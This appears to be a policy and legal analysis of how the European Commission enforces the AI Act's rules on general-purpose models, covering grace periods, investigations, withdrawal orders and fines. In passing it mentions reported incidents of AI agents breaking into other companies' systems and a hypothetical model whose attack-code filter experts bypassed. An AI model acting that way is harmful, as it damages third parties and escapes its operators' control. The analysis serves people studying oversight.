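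It is unclear how many of the closed models EU customers could still use in late 2026. A model guaranteed until May 2026 may have stayed available after that. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also resell models on their own schedules, so a model may remain available after its developer stops offering it. As OpenAI's decision shows, a developer can also remove a model from a consumer app while it continues to run inside thousands of business products.

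Still, developers replace closed models quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about a year on Anthropic's platform. If other closed models last two years, nearly all of those on sale in July 2025 will be gone by August 2027. The extension, though written as a postponement, would then exempt their providers from ever having to comply for those models.

### Open-weight models

A developer can switch off a closed model, but it can't fully withdraw an open-weight one, because deleting its own download page leaves copies on other sites and on users' computers. Companies may well still be running Llama 3.1 405B in August 2027, when Meta's duties for it begin. That model is well above the threshold for systemic risk, so Meta will have to evaluate it and mitigate its risks. Meta can publish test results, warnings and safer versions, but it can't force anyone to install the safer versions. Protecting the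 weights from theft will be pointless, since anyone can download them.

Meta probably can't use the open-source exemption for its smaller Llama models either. The Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission gives restrictions based on user numbers as an example of terms that disqualify a licence. So Meta would have to provide the full documentation for those models too.

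Meta does not license Llama 4 to people and companies based in the EU, but its terms allow end users there to use products that contain the model. Under the guidelines, a developer avoids becoming the provider in the EU only if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of its model there, including in other firms' products. Meta's terms don't seem to meet that standard. If Llama 4 first reached the EU after 2 August 2025, in another company's product, it would not qualify for the extension, and Meta might have had duties from the day it arrived.

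A developer can also publish the weights of an older model later without losing the extension. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in late August 2025 but had already offered the model as a service. Placing a model on the market means first making it available, so the earlier date should count if the service was open to EU customers. That date stays the same even though publishing the weights lets users remove the model's safeguards, which changes its risks considerably.

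### How much the extension weakens deterrence

For the most part, the extension hardly matters for the closed models that were on sale in July 2025, because providers replace their models so quickly. By late 2026 these models were well behind the frontier, and any dangerous capability they had was probably available in a newer model whose provider already had duties under the Act. The extension saves their providers some paperwork and the cost of evaluating models that they had already tested before release.

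The shared base models are a bigger concern. A provider that releases a much more capable version of an older model in November 2026 can claim nine months without any risk of a fine under the model rules, whatever the chance of detection. The Commission couldn't punish the provider later for skipping tests at launch, because on this reading no duty applied then. As in the gap year, this weakens the duties that matter most at release.

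I would not expect providers to avoid new pre-training runs just to keep the extension.

Frontier developers gain far more from a better base model than from a few months without the Act's duties. But a provider that already planned to reuse an old base can claim the extension without changing its plans, and the Commission would need details of the training to dispute the claim. Signatories of the Code of Practice have less reason to claim it, because they have promised to assess their most capable models and would have to explain to the AI Office why a new flagship model was exempt.

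The extension also favours established firms. A company that had a frontier model on the market before August 2025 can build on it until 2027, while a newcomer has duties from its first release. The Commission partly offsets this by promising "particular consideration" to providers that had no model with systemic risk on the market by August 2025, but that promise is much vaguer than a deadline in the law.

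The advantage shrinks as August 2027 approaches and as providers replace their old base models. A version released in June 2027 would gain only two months. The Commission could also end most of the advantage sooner by revising its guidelines and applying the one-third threshold to original providers, as it first proposed. It would probably have to give them some notice, which would use up part of the remaining time.

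## From an information request to a fine or a withdrawal order

For a model outside the grace periods, the Commission can go from a suspicion to a fine or a withdrawal order, but the law sets few deadlines for the steps in between. In a hypothetical case, a frontier provider releases a model with systemic risk in January 2027 and states in its documentation that tests found no serious ability to carry out cyberattacks. In March, a company that builds security software on the model finds that the model writes working attack code with little prompting, and complains to the AI Office.

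Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the Act set out the main steps. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds details such as what access to a model includes and how long the Commission may wait before imposing a fine. A web edition of that regulation, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), gives 10 August 2026 as the date it entered into force, eight days after the Commission's powers began. The delay probably made no difference, because the Commission could already request information and no case could have reached the later steps in that time.

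| Step | Time limit in the law | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | None | March 2027 |
| Request for information | The Commission sets one for each request | April to June 2027 |
| Evaluation of the model | The Commission sets one for giving access | September to December 2027 |
| Dialogue and request for measures | At least 10 working days for the provider to respond | January to April 2028 |
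| Opening of proceedings | None | May 2028 |
| Preliminary findings | At least 21 days for the provider to respond | September 2028 |
| Fine | Five years from the end of the breach, with extensions | March 2029 |
| Final judgment | None | 2034 |

The dates in the last column are guesses. Two years from complaint to fine is roughly how long the Commission took in its case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened that case in December 2023 and fined X in December 2025.

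### The complaint

Article 89 of the amended Act, as published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), gives downstream providers a right to complain. These are companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. Their complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why they think the model's provider broke them. Other people can use the AI Office's complaint and whistleblower tools, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

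A case can also start without a complaint. The Commission can act on its own initiative or at the request of a national authority. Its scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

None of this obliges the Commission to investigate, so a case can end here without anyone outside knowing. A complainant has a right to comment only if the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them. Downstream companies also have a reason not to complain, since they depend on the provider for access, prices and technical support.

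### The request for information

The Commission's usual next step is to request information. It can ask for the documentation that the provider already had to write, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Article 91 of the AI Act requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

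The AI Office headed its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. That heading could mislead providers, because under EU competition law a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is false or misleading. The Digital Omnibus introduced the same distinction between simple and binding requests for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91 makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. A provider that treated the request as voluntary would therefore run a considerable risk of a fine, though it could argue in court that the heading had misled it.

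The law sets no minimum or maximum time for the reply. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline, and the Commission considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm the investigation. In the invented case, the provider gets two extra weeks and hands over a test report, which shows that it tested an early version of the model for cyberattack skills but didn't repeat the tests on the version it released. The AI Office sends follow-up questions, which take another month.

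A provider can slow the information request step by answering narrowly, so that the AI Office has to ask follow-up questions. The provider can't do this indefinitely, because an incomplete answer is grounds for a fine, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the information is insufficient.

### The evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to assess compliance when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but doesn't need its consent.

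The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the access may include the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot formally comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

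When the Commission tests a model, it may require the provider to switch off logging of the tests. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' prompts, learn which weaknesses they had found, and patch only those before the evaluation ended.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any provider or have had contracts with one in the past 12 months. Many of the people best able to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities have recently worked for a frontier developer. Christoph says the pool of qualified evaluators is even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The provider may object to an expert. An objection doesn't suspend the evaluation, but the Commission has to deal with it.

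Security is also likely to cause delay, because a provider that must protect its weights from theft has a fair reason to resist sending them to the Commission. The regulation leaves room for a compromise in which the Commission examines the weights on the provider's own servers. An American provider might also argue that US export rules forbid the transfer. The regulation does not address that conflict, and the provider would probably have to show that it had at least applied for a US licence.

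If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it but can't enter its offices. The Omnibus gave the AI Office power to carry out on-site inspections for certain AI systems, and to order companies to preserve documents, but the articles on models contain neither power. A provider that expected the evaluation to uncover something very damaging might prefer a fine for refusing access, especially as the cap is the same as for any violation the evaluation uncovered.

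In the hypothetical case, the provider cooperates. By December 2027, the experts have shown that the model can break into a realistic company network without human help, a capability the provider had ruled out in its documentation.

### Dialogue, commitments and measures

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to take three kinds of measures: steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigation of a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.

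The list includes the paperwork duties in Article 53 and the EU representative required by Article 54, but omits the safety duties in Article 55. If a provider reports incidents late or protects its weights badly, the Commission can fine it, but has no express power to request that it comply unless an evaluation has raised a serious concern. The Commission could arguably request a withdrawal, which would be far harsher. The omission looks like a drafting error, and the Omnibus did not correct it.

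Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the EU competition law procedure that lets firms settle a case without a finding that they broke the law, and warns that vague commitments would show providers that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

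Commitments could weaken deterrence even if they are precise. A provider that skips an expensive test, gets caught and then promises to run it has lost little except time and legal fees. If providers expect most cases to end this way, the expected sanction for a first breach is close to zero, however high the cap on fines. The Commission can avoid this by accepting commitments while still fining the provider for the past breach. The text seems to allow this, because under it the Commission "may" close the matter but doesn't have to.

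It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a commitment. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but the provider offers a commitment and the Commission only accepts it. By contrast, the Omnibus expressly lists the breach of a binding commitment as an offence for AI systems, and a provider could cite this difference in its defence. The Commission would be safer reopening the case, which Article 6 of the implementing regulation allows when a provider breaks its commitments, and fining the original breach.

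The Commission must hear the provider before it requests a measure. Article 94 applies the procedural rights in Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product safety checks. The Commission must tell the provider the exact grounds for the measure and give it at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.

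In the invented case, the provider offers a filter that blocks requests for attack code. The experts get around it within a week, so the Commission rejects the offer and requests stronger safeguards by the end of April 2028. The provider adds some of them and disputes the rest.

### Opening proceedings and urgent measures

In May 2028, the Commission opens formal proceedings, which it must do before it can impose a fine. This gives it no new investigative powers, because Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets it use all of them beforehand. The main effect is that the provider, its investors and its customers learn that a fine is now a real possibility.

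Under the same article, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This is the fastest power in the procedure, and it requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider seems to have broken the rules. In the invented case, it could have used this power in spring 2027, as soon as it had reproduced the complainant's results.

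However, this power may not survive a challenge in court. The Act doesn't mention interim measures against model providers. It only requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a provider could argue that an emergency sales ban is neither. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, provides for interim measures in the text that Parliament and the Council passed.

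The Commission could plausibly argue that it has an implied power to order interim measures. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order such measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because its power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective. Article 93 already lets the Commission request a withdrawal, so a temporary one is arguably part of the same power. Even then, it is doubtful whether the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring an interim measure, since Article 101 mentions only measures requested under Article 93. A cautious Commission would therefore make an urgent request under Article 93 instead and hear the provider afterwards.

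### Preliminary findings and access to the file

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the provider did wrong. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. Its reply can't exceed 50 pages, or about 235,000 characters, though evidence in annexes doesn't count. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. These limits are meant to stop a large company from overwhelming a small team with documents, although it could still do so to some extent through the annexes.

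The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly the whole file without redactions, but may not share the contents with the provider. They can't see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

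Disputes over confidential documents can take months in competition cases, where the file often contains material from dozens of rival firms. They should be shorter under the AI Act, because most of the evidence about a model comes from its provider. A complainant's documents are the likely exception. If the Commission wants to disclose information that the complainant considers secret, the complainant has a week to object, and the Commission may then have to adopt a separate decision.

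The Commission has no deadline for its final decision. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. It can reopen them later, for instance if the provider misled it or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

### Limitation periods

A provider can't expect to avoid a fine by waiting. Article 10 of the implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose one, and if the breach is continuing, the five years start on the day it ends. Any investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years.

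Suppose the provider in the invented case fixes its model on 1 December 2027. The Commission could then fine it until December 2032 without taking any further step. Another request for information in November 2032 would extend this to November 2037. The absolute limit is twice the normal five-year period, which ends in December 2037, plus any time a court spends reviewing the Commission's decision. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it under Article 11.

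These periods give the Commission ample time even if a provider delays every step, but they also remove one source of pressure on it to finish. A frontier model may be on sale for only a year or two, so the Commission could lawfully fine a provider for a model that nobody has used for most of a decade.

### Court review

The provider has two months to challenge the fine before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the courts have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine and may "cancel, reduce or increase" it. A challenge therefore carries some risk, though the courts very rarely increase fines.

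Five years for both courts would be fairly quick. Google's challenge to its 2017 fine for favouring its own shopping service ended in September 2024, more than seven years after the Commission's decision. This delay is of limited benefit to a provider, because a challenge doesn't automatically suspend the fine. The provider has to pay provisionally or give a bank guarantee, and if it chooses the guarantee and loses, it owes interest at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 1.5 percentage points. The formula for the expected sanction should therefore discount the fine for each year in court only by the difference between what the firm can earn on the money and that interest rate.

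The provider pays no interest for the years before the decision, so the whole of that delay reduces the present value of a fine. The alleged danger also remains during those years unless the Commission has secured a measure in the meantime.

### The threshold for a withdrawal

The Act sets a vague threshold for taking a model off the market. Article 93 lets the Commission request this "where necessary and appropriate" and adds no further condition. Read literally, it doesn't require an evaluation for this step, although it does require one for a request for mitigation, which is milder.

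A court would almost certainly demand more. The recital on these powers, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the provider's obligations, which implies that the Commission needs at least a likely breach. The principle of proportionality, which binds every EU institution, also requires a measure to suit its aim, go no further than necessary and impose no burden out of proportion to its benefit. In the invented case, the Commission would have to explain why better safeguards, or limiting the model to vetted customers, would not be enough.

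The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. By analogy, withdrawing a model would mean that the provider stops offering it, and recalling it would mean that the provider also disables it for existing users. For a closed model, the two are nearly the same, because the provider can cut off access from its own servers. Recalling an open-weight model would have little effect, because the provider can't disable copies that users have already downloaded.

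The Act also calls a withdrawal order a request, although refusing it is an offence. If the provider refused, the Commission could fine it up to the cap but couldn't take the model offline itself. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate daily until a firm obeys, but its first paragraph empowers the Commission to impose only fines. Still, a company that sells to European banks and governments seems unlikely to defy the Commission openly, because those customers would hardly want to keep using a model that the Commission had told the company to withdraw.

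### Whether the threat is credible

On 11 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the news agency AFP for the remark, reports that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, up to removal from the market.

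The threat of a ban deters a firm only if the firm believes the Commission would carry it out, and a ban would hurt European users first. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature alone in the six months to September 2025. Banning everything OpenAI offers would immediately disrupt schools, companies and public offices. It's hard to imagine the Commission ordering such a ban, or a court upholding it, for a breach that concerns one model.

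An order against one new model is much more plausible. Customers could go back to its predecessor or switch to a competitor, as they often do when a provider retires a model. Such an order would harm users least in the first weeks after release, before companies have built and tested products on the model, but it may harm the provider most then, because much of what the provider hoped to gain was an early lead over competitors.

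The ordinary procedure is too slow. In the invented case, the evaluation ends eleven months after release, when the model is either built into thousands of products or already obsolete. The threat of withdrawal is therefore credible mainly if the Commission can act within weeks, and to do that it would have to rely on the urgent procedures whose legal basis is least certain. The AI Office would also need testers who could confirm a dangerous capability that quickly.

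Providers might struggle to get a withdrawal order suspended in court. A provider could ask the General Court to suspend the order until it had ruled on the case, but it would have to show serious and irreparable harm, and lost sales alone rarely qualify. In 2023, at Amazon's request, the General Court's president suspended the company's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a register of advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned that suspension in March 2024, because a delay of possibly several years would have undermined the law's aims. This precedent helps the Commission only to some extent, because a sales ban is a far greater burden than a register of advertisements. But the public interest in stopping an imminent danger would also be much stronger than the interest in publishing a register.

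A withdrawal order is also of little use against an unreleased model, because the model isn't on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how a Google model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and says that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. Lawyers also dispute the Act's reach over similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). At most, the Commission could delay a model's release, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among its powers.

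### The American withdrawal of June 2026

The United States has already forced a frontier provider, Anthropic, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Commerce Department did so on 12 June 2026 using export controls, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the president's executive order on AI that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

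The episode weakens the argument that such orders are unthinkable, because Anthropic obeyed and its customers coped for 19 days. It also suggests that governments can order a short withdrawal, instead of a permanent ban, to get changes or information from a provider. The Commission could similarly request a withdrawal and promise to lift it once the provider had passed specific tests.

The American government has far more power over these firms, though. Anthropic has its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its computing capacity in the United States, and breaking export controls can be a crime there. The Commission controls access to one foreign market, and it must hear the provider and justify its choice of measure to a court. The American order shows that a provider can switch off a flagship model quickly when it has to, but it doesn't show whether a provider would do so for the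 Commission.

The episode also weakens the EU's leverage. Export controls govern sales abroad, so European customers were presumably among those who lost access, and the EU had no say. If the Commission worries about Europe's dependence on American models, it may hesitate to cause more interruptions itself. It may also expect the US government to treat an EU order against an American company as a trade dispute.

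### Products that firms have kept out of the EU

Providers can in turn threaten to keep their products out of Europe. In May 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

Firms have often delayed products, but most of these delays have been short:

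- **ChatGPT in Italy:** OpenAI blocked Italian users at the end of March 2023 after the national privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing their data. It restored the service four weeks later, with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.
- **Google Bard:** Google opened its chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. The Irish privacy regulator held up the planned June launch because it had not received enough information, and Google launched in July after making changes.
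- **Apple Intelligence:** In June 2024, Apple said that it would withhold its AI features from the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American release.
- **OpenAI's Sora:** The video generator came out in December 2024 without the EU and arrived there at the end of February 2025. OpenAI had also left out the United Kingdom, where the AI Act doesn't apply.
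- **Meta's multimodal Llama models:** In July 2024, Meta said that it would not release its coming open-weight models that process images in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Llama 4's exclusion of EU companies followed in 2025.

The Italian case is the closest precedent for a withdrawal order. A national regulator with a small staff got ChatGPT, one of the world's best-known AI products, taken offline in Italy within a day or so, and OpenAI made changes to restore it. This suggests the Commission could also get a developer to comply. But ChatGPT was only four months old, few Italian businesses depended on it, and the changes cost OpenAI little. OpenAI might have fought much harder against an order to retrain the model.

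In the Bard case, the regulator had leverage before the launch because Google wanted something from it and Europeans didn't yet have access to lose. The Commission is in a weaker position under the AI Act because a provider doesn't need its approval to release a model.

Apple and Meta used delays partly as pressure, since both publicly blamed EU rules and wanted them changed. Money probably explains the difference between them. Apple sells expensive phones in Europe and was advertising them with these features, so every month of delay cost it money. Meta gave its Llama models away and could keep them out of the EU at little direct cost, while European developers lost a free tool. A firm's threat to withhold a product is most believable when it earns little from that product in Europe, which is also when the Commission's threat to remove a model is least effective.

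By that measure, the Commission has more leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which charge for their models, than it ever had over Meta with its free ones. However, none of these delays resulted from the AI Act's rules on models. Most of the disputes were about privacy or competition law, and a provider ordered to weaken its best model for safety reasons might weigh the European market differently. It could also offer Europeans an older or more restricted version, as software companies have long done, and let those customers complain to their own governments.

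## How the fine on a model provider is set

The Commission will rarely take a model off the market, so for most breaches the relevant sanction is a fine. Article 101 caps the fine but leaves open whose turnover counts, how many fines the Commission can impose, and how the Commission should choose an amount below the cap.

### The cap

If $S$ is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the cap in the text of Article 101 that the European Commission publishes is

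$$F_{max} = \max(0.03 \times S,\ €15\text{ million})$$

The cap is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, €15 million is 15 percent of turnover, and for one with a turnover of €20 million it is 75 percent.

Article 99, which covers penalties under most of the rest of the Act, sets a lower maximum fine for small firms. In the amended version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, and the Digital Omnibus extended most of this relief to somewhat larger firms. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers. A company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000 under the 3 percent tier of Article 99, but up to €15 million as a model provider. The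 Commission would have to stay far below €15 million, since the fine must be proportionate.

The cap is low relative to the funds of a start-up that has raised billions but sells almost nothing. Such a company risks a fine of no more than €15 million, which may be less than the cost of one large training run.

Article 101 also doesn't specify which event the "preceding" year precedes. In competition law it is normally the Commission's decision, and the same reading seems likely here. For a provider whose sales grow quickly, a slow procedure then raises the cap. If turnover grows at a yearly rate $g$ and the firm earns a return $r$ on its money, the present value of the percentage cap after $T$ years is

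$$0.03 \times S \times \left(\frac{1+g}{1+r}\right)^{T}$$

If a company's revenue grows 50 percent a year and its money earns a 10 percent annual return, the maximum fine in two years has a present value about 86 percent higher than the maximum fine today. Delay therefore weakens the threat of a fine less for AI companies than for a mature industry, at least while the boom lasts.

### Whose turnover counts

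Article 101 refers to model providers and "their" turnover, whereas Article 99 sets its percentages for an offender that is an "undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can consist of several companies under common control. If the same idea applies to Article 101, the Commission can use the whole group's turnover to calculate the cap.

The best precedent concerns ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that prosecutors accused of mishandling the data of at least 350,000 former customers. ILVA's turnover was about €241 million, and its parent group's was about €881 million. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, caps such fines at 4 percent of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would therefore be about €35 million on the group's turnover and €20 million on ILVA's own. The trial court refused to count the group's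 turnover because prosecutors had charged only the subsidiary. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held instead that the turnover of the whole undertaking determines the maximum. It added that the fine itself is calculated separately, though the authority must also consider the group when it judges what the offender can afford.

However, the Court relied on a GDPR recital that expressly gives "undertaking" its competition-law meaning. Article 101 doesn't contain the word, and the AI Act has no equivalent recital. A provider would argue that lawmakers used "undertaking" in Article 99 and must have left it out of Article 101 deliberately, and that courts read penalties strictly. The Commission could reply that Article 99 needed the term because it also covers individuals and public bodies, so its absence from Article 101 isn't evidence of how lawmakers meant to treat corporate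 groups.

I think the Commission has the better argument, because Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive. Suppose a group with a turnover of €100 billion puts its model business into a subsidiary with sales of €200 million. If only the subsidiary's turnover counted, the cap would fall from €3 billion to €15 million. The Court of Justice is unlikely to accept a reading that lets a firm cut its maximum fine by 99.5 percent by reorganising. But no court has ruled on the question, and any provider with a large parent company would contest the Commission's reading.

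Whether the fine is based on the provider's own revenue or the whole group's matters little for Google and Meta, where the company that offers the models also earns nearly all of the group's revenue. It matters more for xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, because the group's revenue would include sales of launches and satellite internet. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic probably make no difference, because companies form one undertaking only if one has decisive influence over the other, and a minority stake rarely gives that.

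### One cap for four grounds

Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine:

- The provider infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act. The article doesn't name them, but they must at least include the duties in Articles 53 and 55.
- It failed to comply with a request for information, or its answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- It failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested, such as a restriction on the model.
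- It refused the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The same cap applies to all four. Christoph wrongly gives a lower maximum, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or deny access. Those figures are in Article 99 of the Act and apply to false or incomplete information given to national authorities and to the private bodies that certify AI systems. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI laws around the world, gives too high a maximum for model providers, 7 percent or €35 million, which is the cap for prohibited AI practices.

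The actual 3 percent cap should deter obstruction more than a 1 percent cap would. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion that refused access risks a fine of up to €300 million, compared with €100 million under the lower cap. Under that lower cap, a provider that had committed a serious breach could cut its maximum fine by two thirds by obstructing the investigation. Because the same cap applies to both offences, obstruction doesn't reduce the maximum fine, although a provider can still benefit from it if it keeps the Commission from proving the original breach.

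### Intent or negligence

The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a privacy case about a German landlord that had stored tenants' data for too long, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means for a company. According to the Court's *Press Release No 184/23* (2023), a company is at fault if it "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew. The authority doesn't have to show that the directors were involved, or even identify the person responsible. A company is liable for what anyone does on its behalf in the course of its business.

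If the Court applies this test to Article 101, a provider couldn't escape a fine by blaming a junior engineer for a skipped evaluation. It would have a better defence where the duty is unclear. A provider that tested its model with methods many specialists considered adequate could plausibly say it couldn't have known the Commission would find them insufficient. The Commission has sometimes been lenient about new legal questions in competition law. In 2014 it found that Motorola had abused its patents but imposed no fine, partly because EU courts had not yet ruled on such conduct. The first providers to breach the Act's vaguer safety duties might hope for the same treatment.

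The Code of Practice weakens this defence because it details what the Commission considers adequate. A signatory that omitted one of the Code's measures could hardly claim ignorance, but a firm that hadn't signed could still argue that it had chosen another valid method.

A regulator that neglects the question of fault can lose the whole fine. In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million under the GDPR, and a court annulled the fine in March 2026. The CNPD (2026) says the court upheld almost all of its findings on the breaches. But the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon was negligent, a requirement that the Court of Justice clarified only after the fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the court also objected that the CNPD had not considered the full range of corrective measures. Under Article 101, the Commission could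 not argue that the fault requirement was unclear, because the article states it in its first sentence.

### Choosing an amount below the cap

When the Commission sets the fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and respect the principles of proportionality and appropriateness. Article 99 gives national authorities a much longer list of factors, including the offender's size and market share, its cooperation, whether it reported the breach itself, what it did to limit the harm, and the financial benefit it gained.

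For deterrence, the most important factor missing from Article 101 is the provider's gain from the infringement. The Commission can probably consider it anyway, because Article 101 doesn't present its list of factors as complete, and a fine that left the provider with a profit would hardly be dissuasive. The same reasoning lets the Commission consider the provider's size. In the ILVA case, the Court held that a fine can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive only if it reflects the offender's real economic capacity, and Article 101 uses the same three adjectives.

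The Commission may also consider the effect on other firms. In an October 2024 press release about a cartel of steel producers, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that competition fines should deter all companies, not just prevent the same cartel from forming again. By analogy, the Commission could justify a high first fine under the AI Act as a warning to the rest of the industry.

None of this determines the amount of a fine, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a method that does. The implementing regulation of July 2026 covers procedure and time limits, and in its 2025 guidelines the Commission promised only to consider the factors in Article 101. In competition cases, by contrast, it follows guidelines from 2006, which were among the rules at issue in *Conserve Italia and Conserves France v Commission* (General Court, 2024). Under those guidelines, the Commission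 takes up to 30 percent of the firm's European sales of the products concerned and multiplies it by the number of years the infringement lasted. It then adjusts the result for aggravating and mitigating circumstances and checks it against the cap.

To see what this method would give for a model, take a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and European sales of the model of €1 billion a year. If the Commission chose a share of 10 percent for a breach that lasted 18 months, it would start from

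$$0.10 \times €1\text{ billion} \times 1.5 = €150\text{ million}$$

which is half of the €300 million cap. With a share of 5 percent and a breach of six months, the starting point would be €25 million. For an open-weight model that the provider gives away, it would be zero, so the Commission would need a different base.

The lack of a method makes the fine hard to predict, which is partly a strength. EU courts have accepted in competition cases that companies need not be able to calculate a fine in advance, partly because they might then weigh it against the expected profit. A cautious board may plan for a fine close to the cap, but a less cautious one can assume that a first fine will be small, and nothing the Commission has published contradicts that assumption.

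### What signing the Code changes

Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments that a provider made in a code of practice, or that it offered during an investigation and the Commission made binding. The Commission's guidelines are narrower on code of practice commitments, which it "may" treat as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, and only if the provider has implemented them.

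The guidelines make more sense than a literal reading of the article, which would reward a firm for promises it had broken. A broken promise might even increase the fine, as evidence that the provider knew what it ought to do. But a provider that keeps all its promises will usually have complied with the Act and have nothing to be fined for. The credit is therefore most useful to a provider that keeps only some of its promises, such as one that ran every test in the Code but reported an incident late. The discount for the Code has no fixed size, unlike discounts in competition law such as the 10 percent for firms that settle a cartel case, so nobody can calculate how much signing the Code would reduce a fine.

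Signing the Code also affects the chance of a fine. It spares a provider some requests for information, but the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so signing also gives the AI Office a detailed list of promises to check. Breaking a promise is not itself a ground for a fine, as *Global AI Governance Overview* correctly notes, and the Commission must still prove a breach of the Act.

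The page European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Among the larger developers, the positions are:

| Position | Providers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Can rely on the Code for all the duties it covers |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI | Must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties |
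| Refused | Meta | Must show by other means that it meets every duty |

When the Commission published the first signatures, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that companies that signed the EU's code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's refusal to sign became public in July 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers are not among the signatories either.

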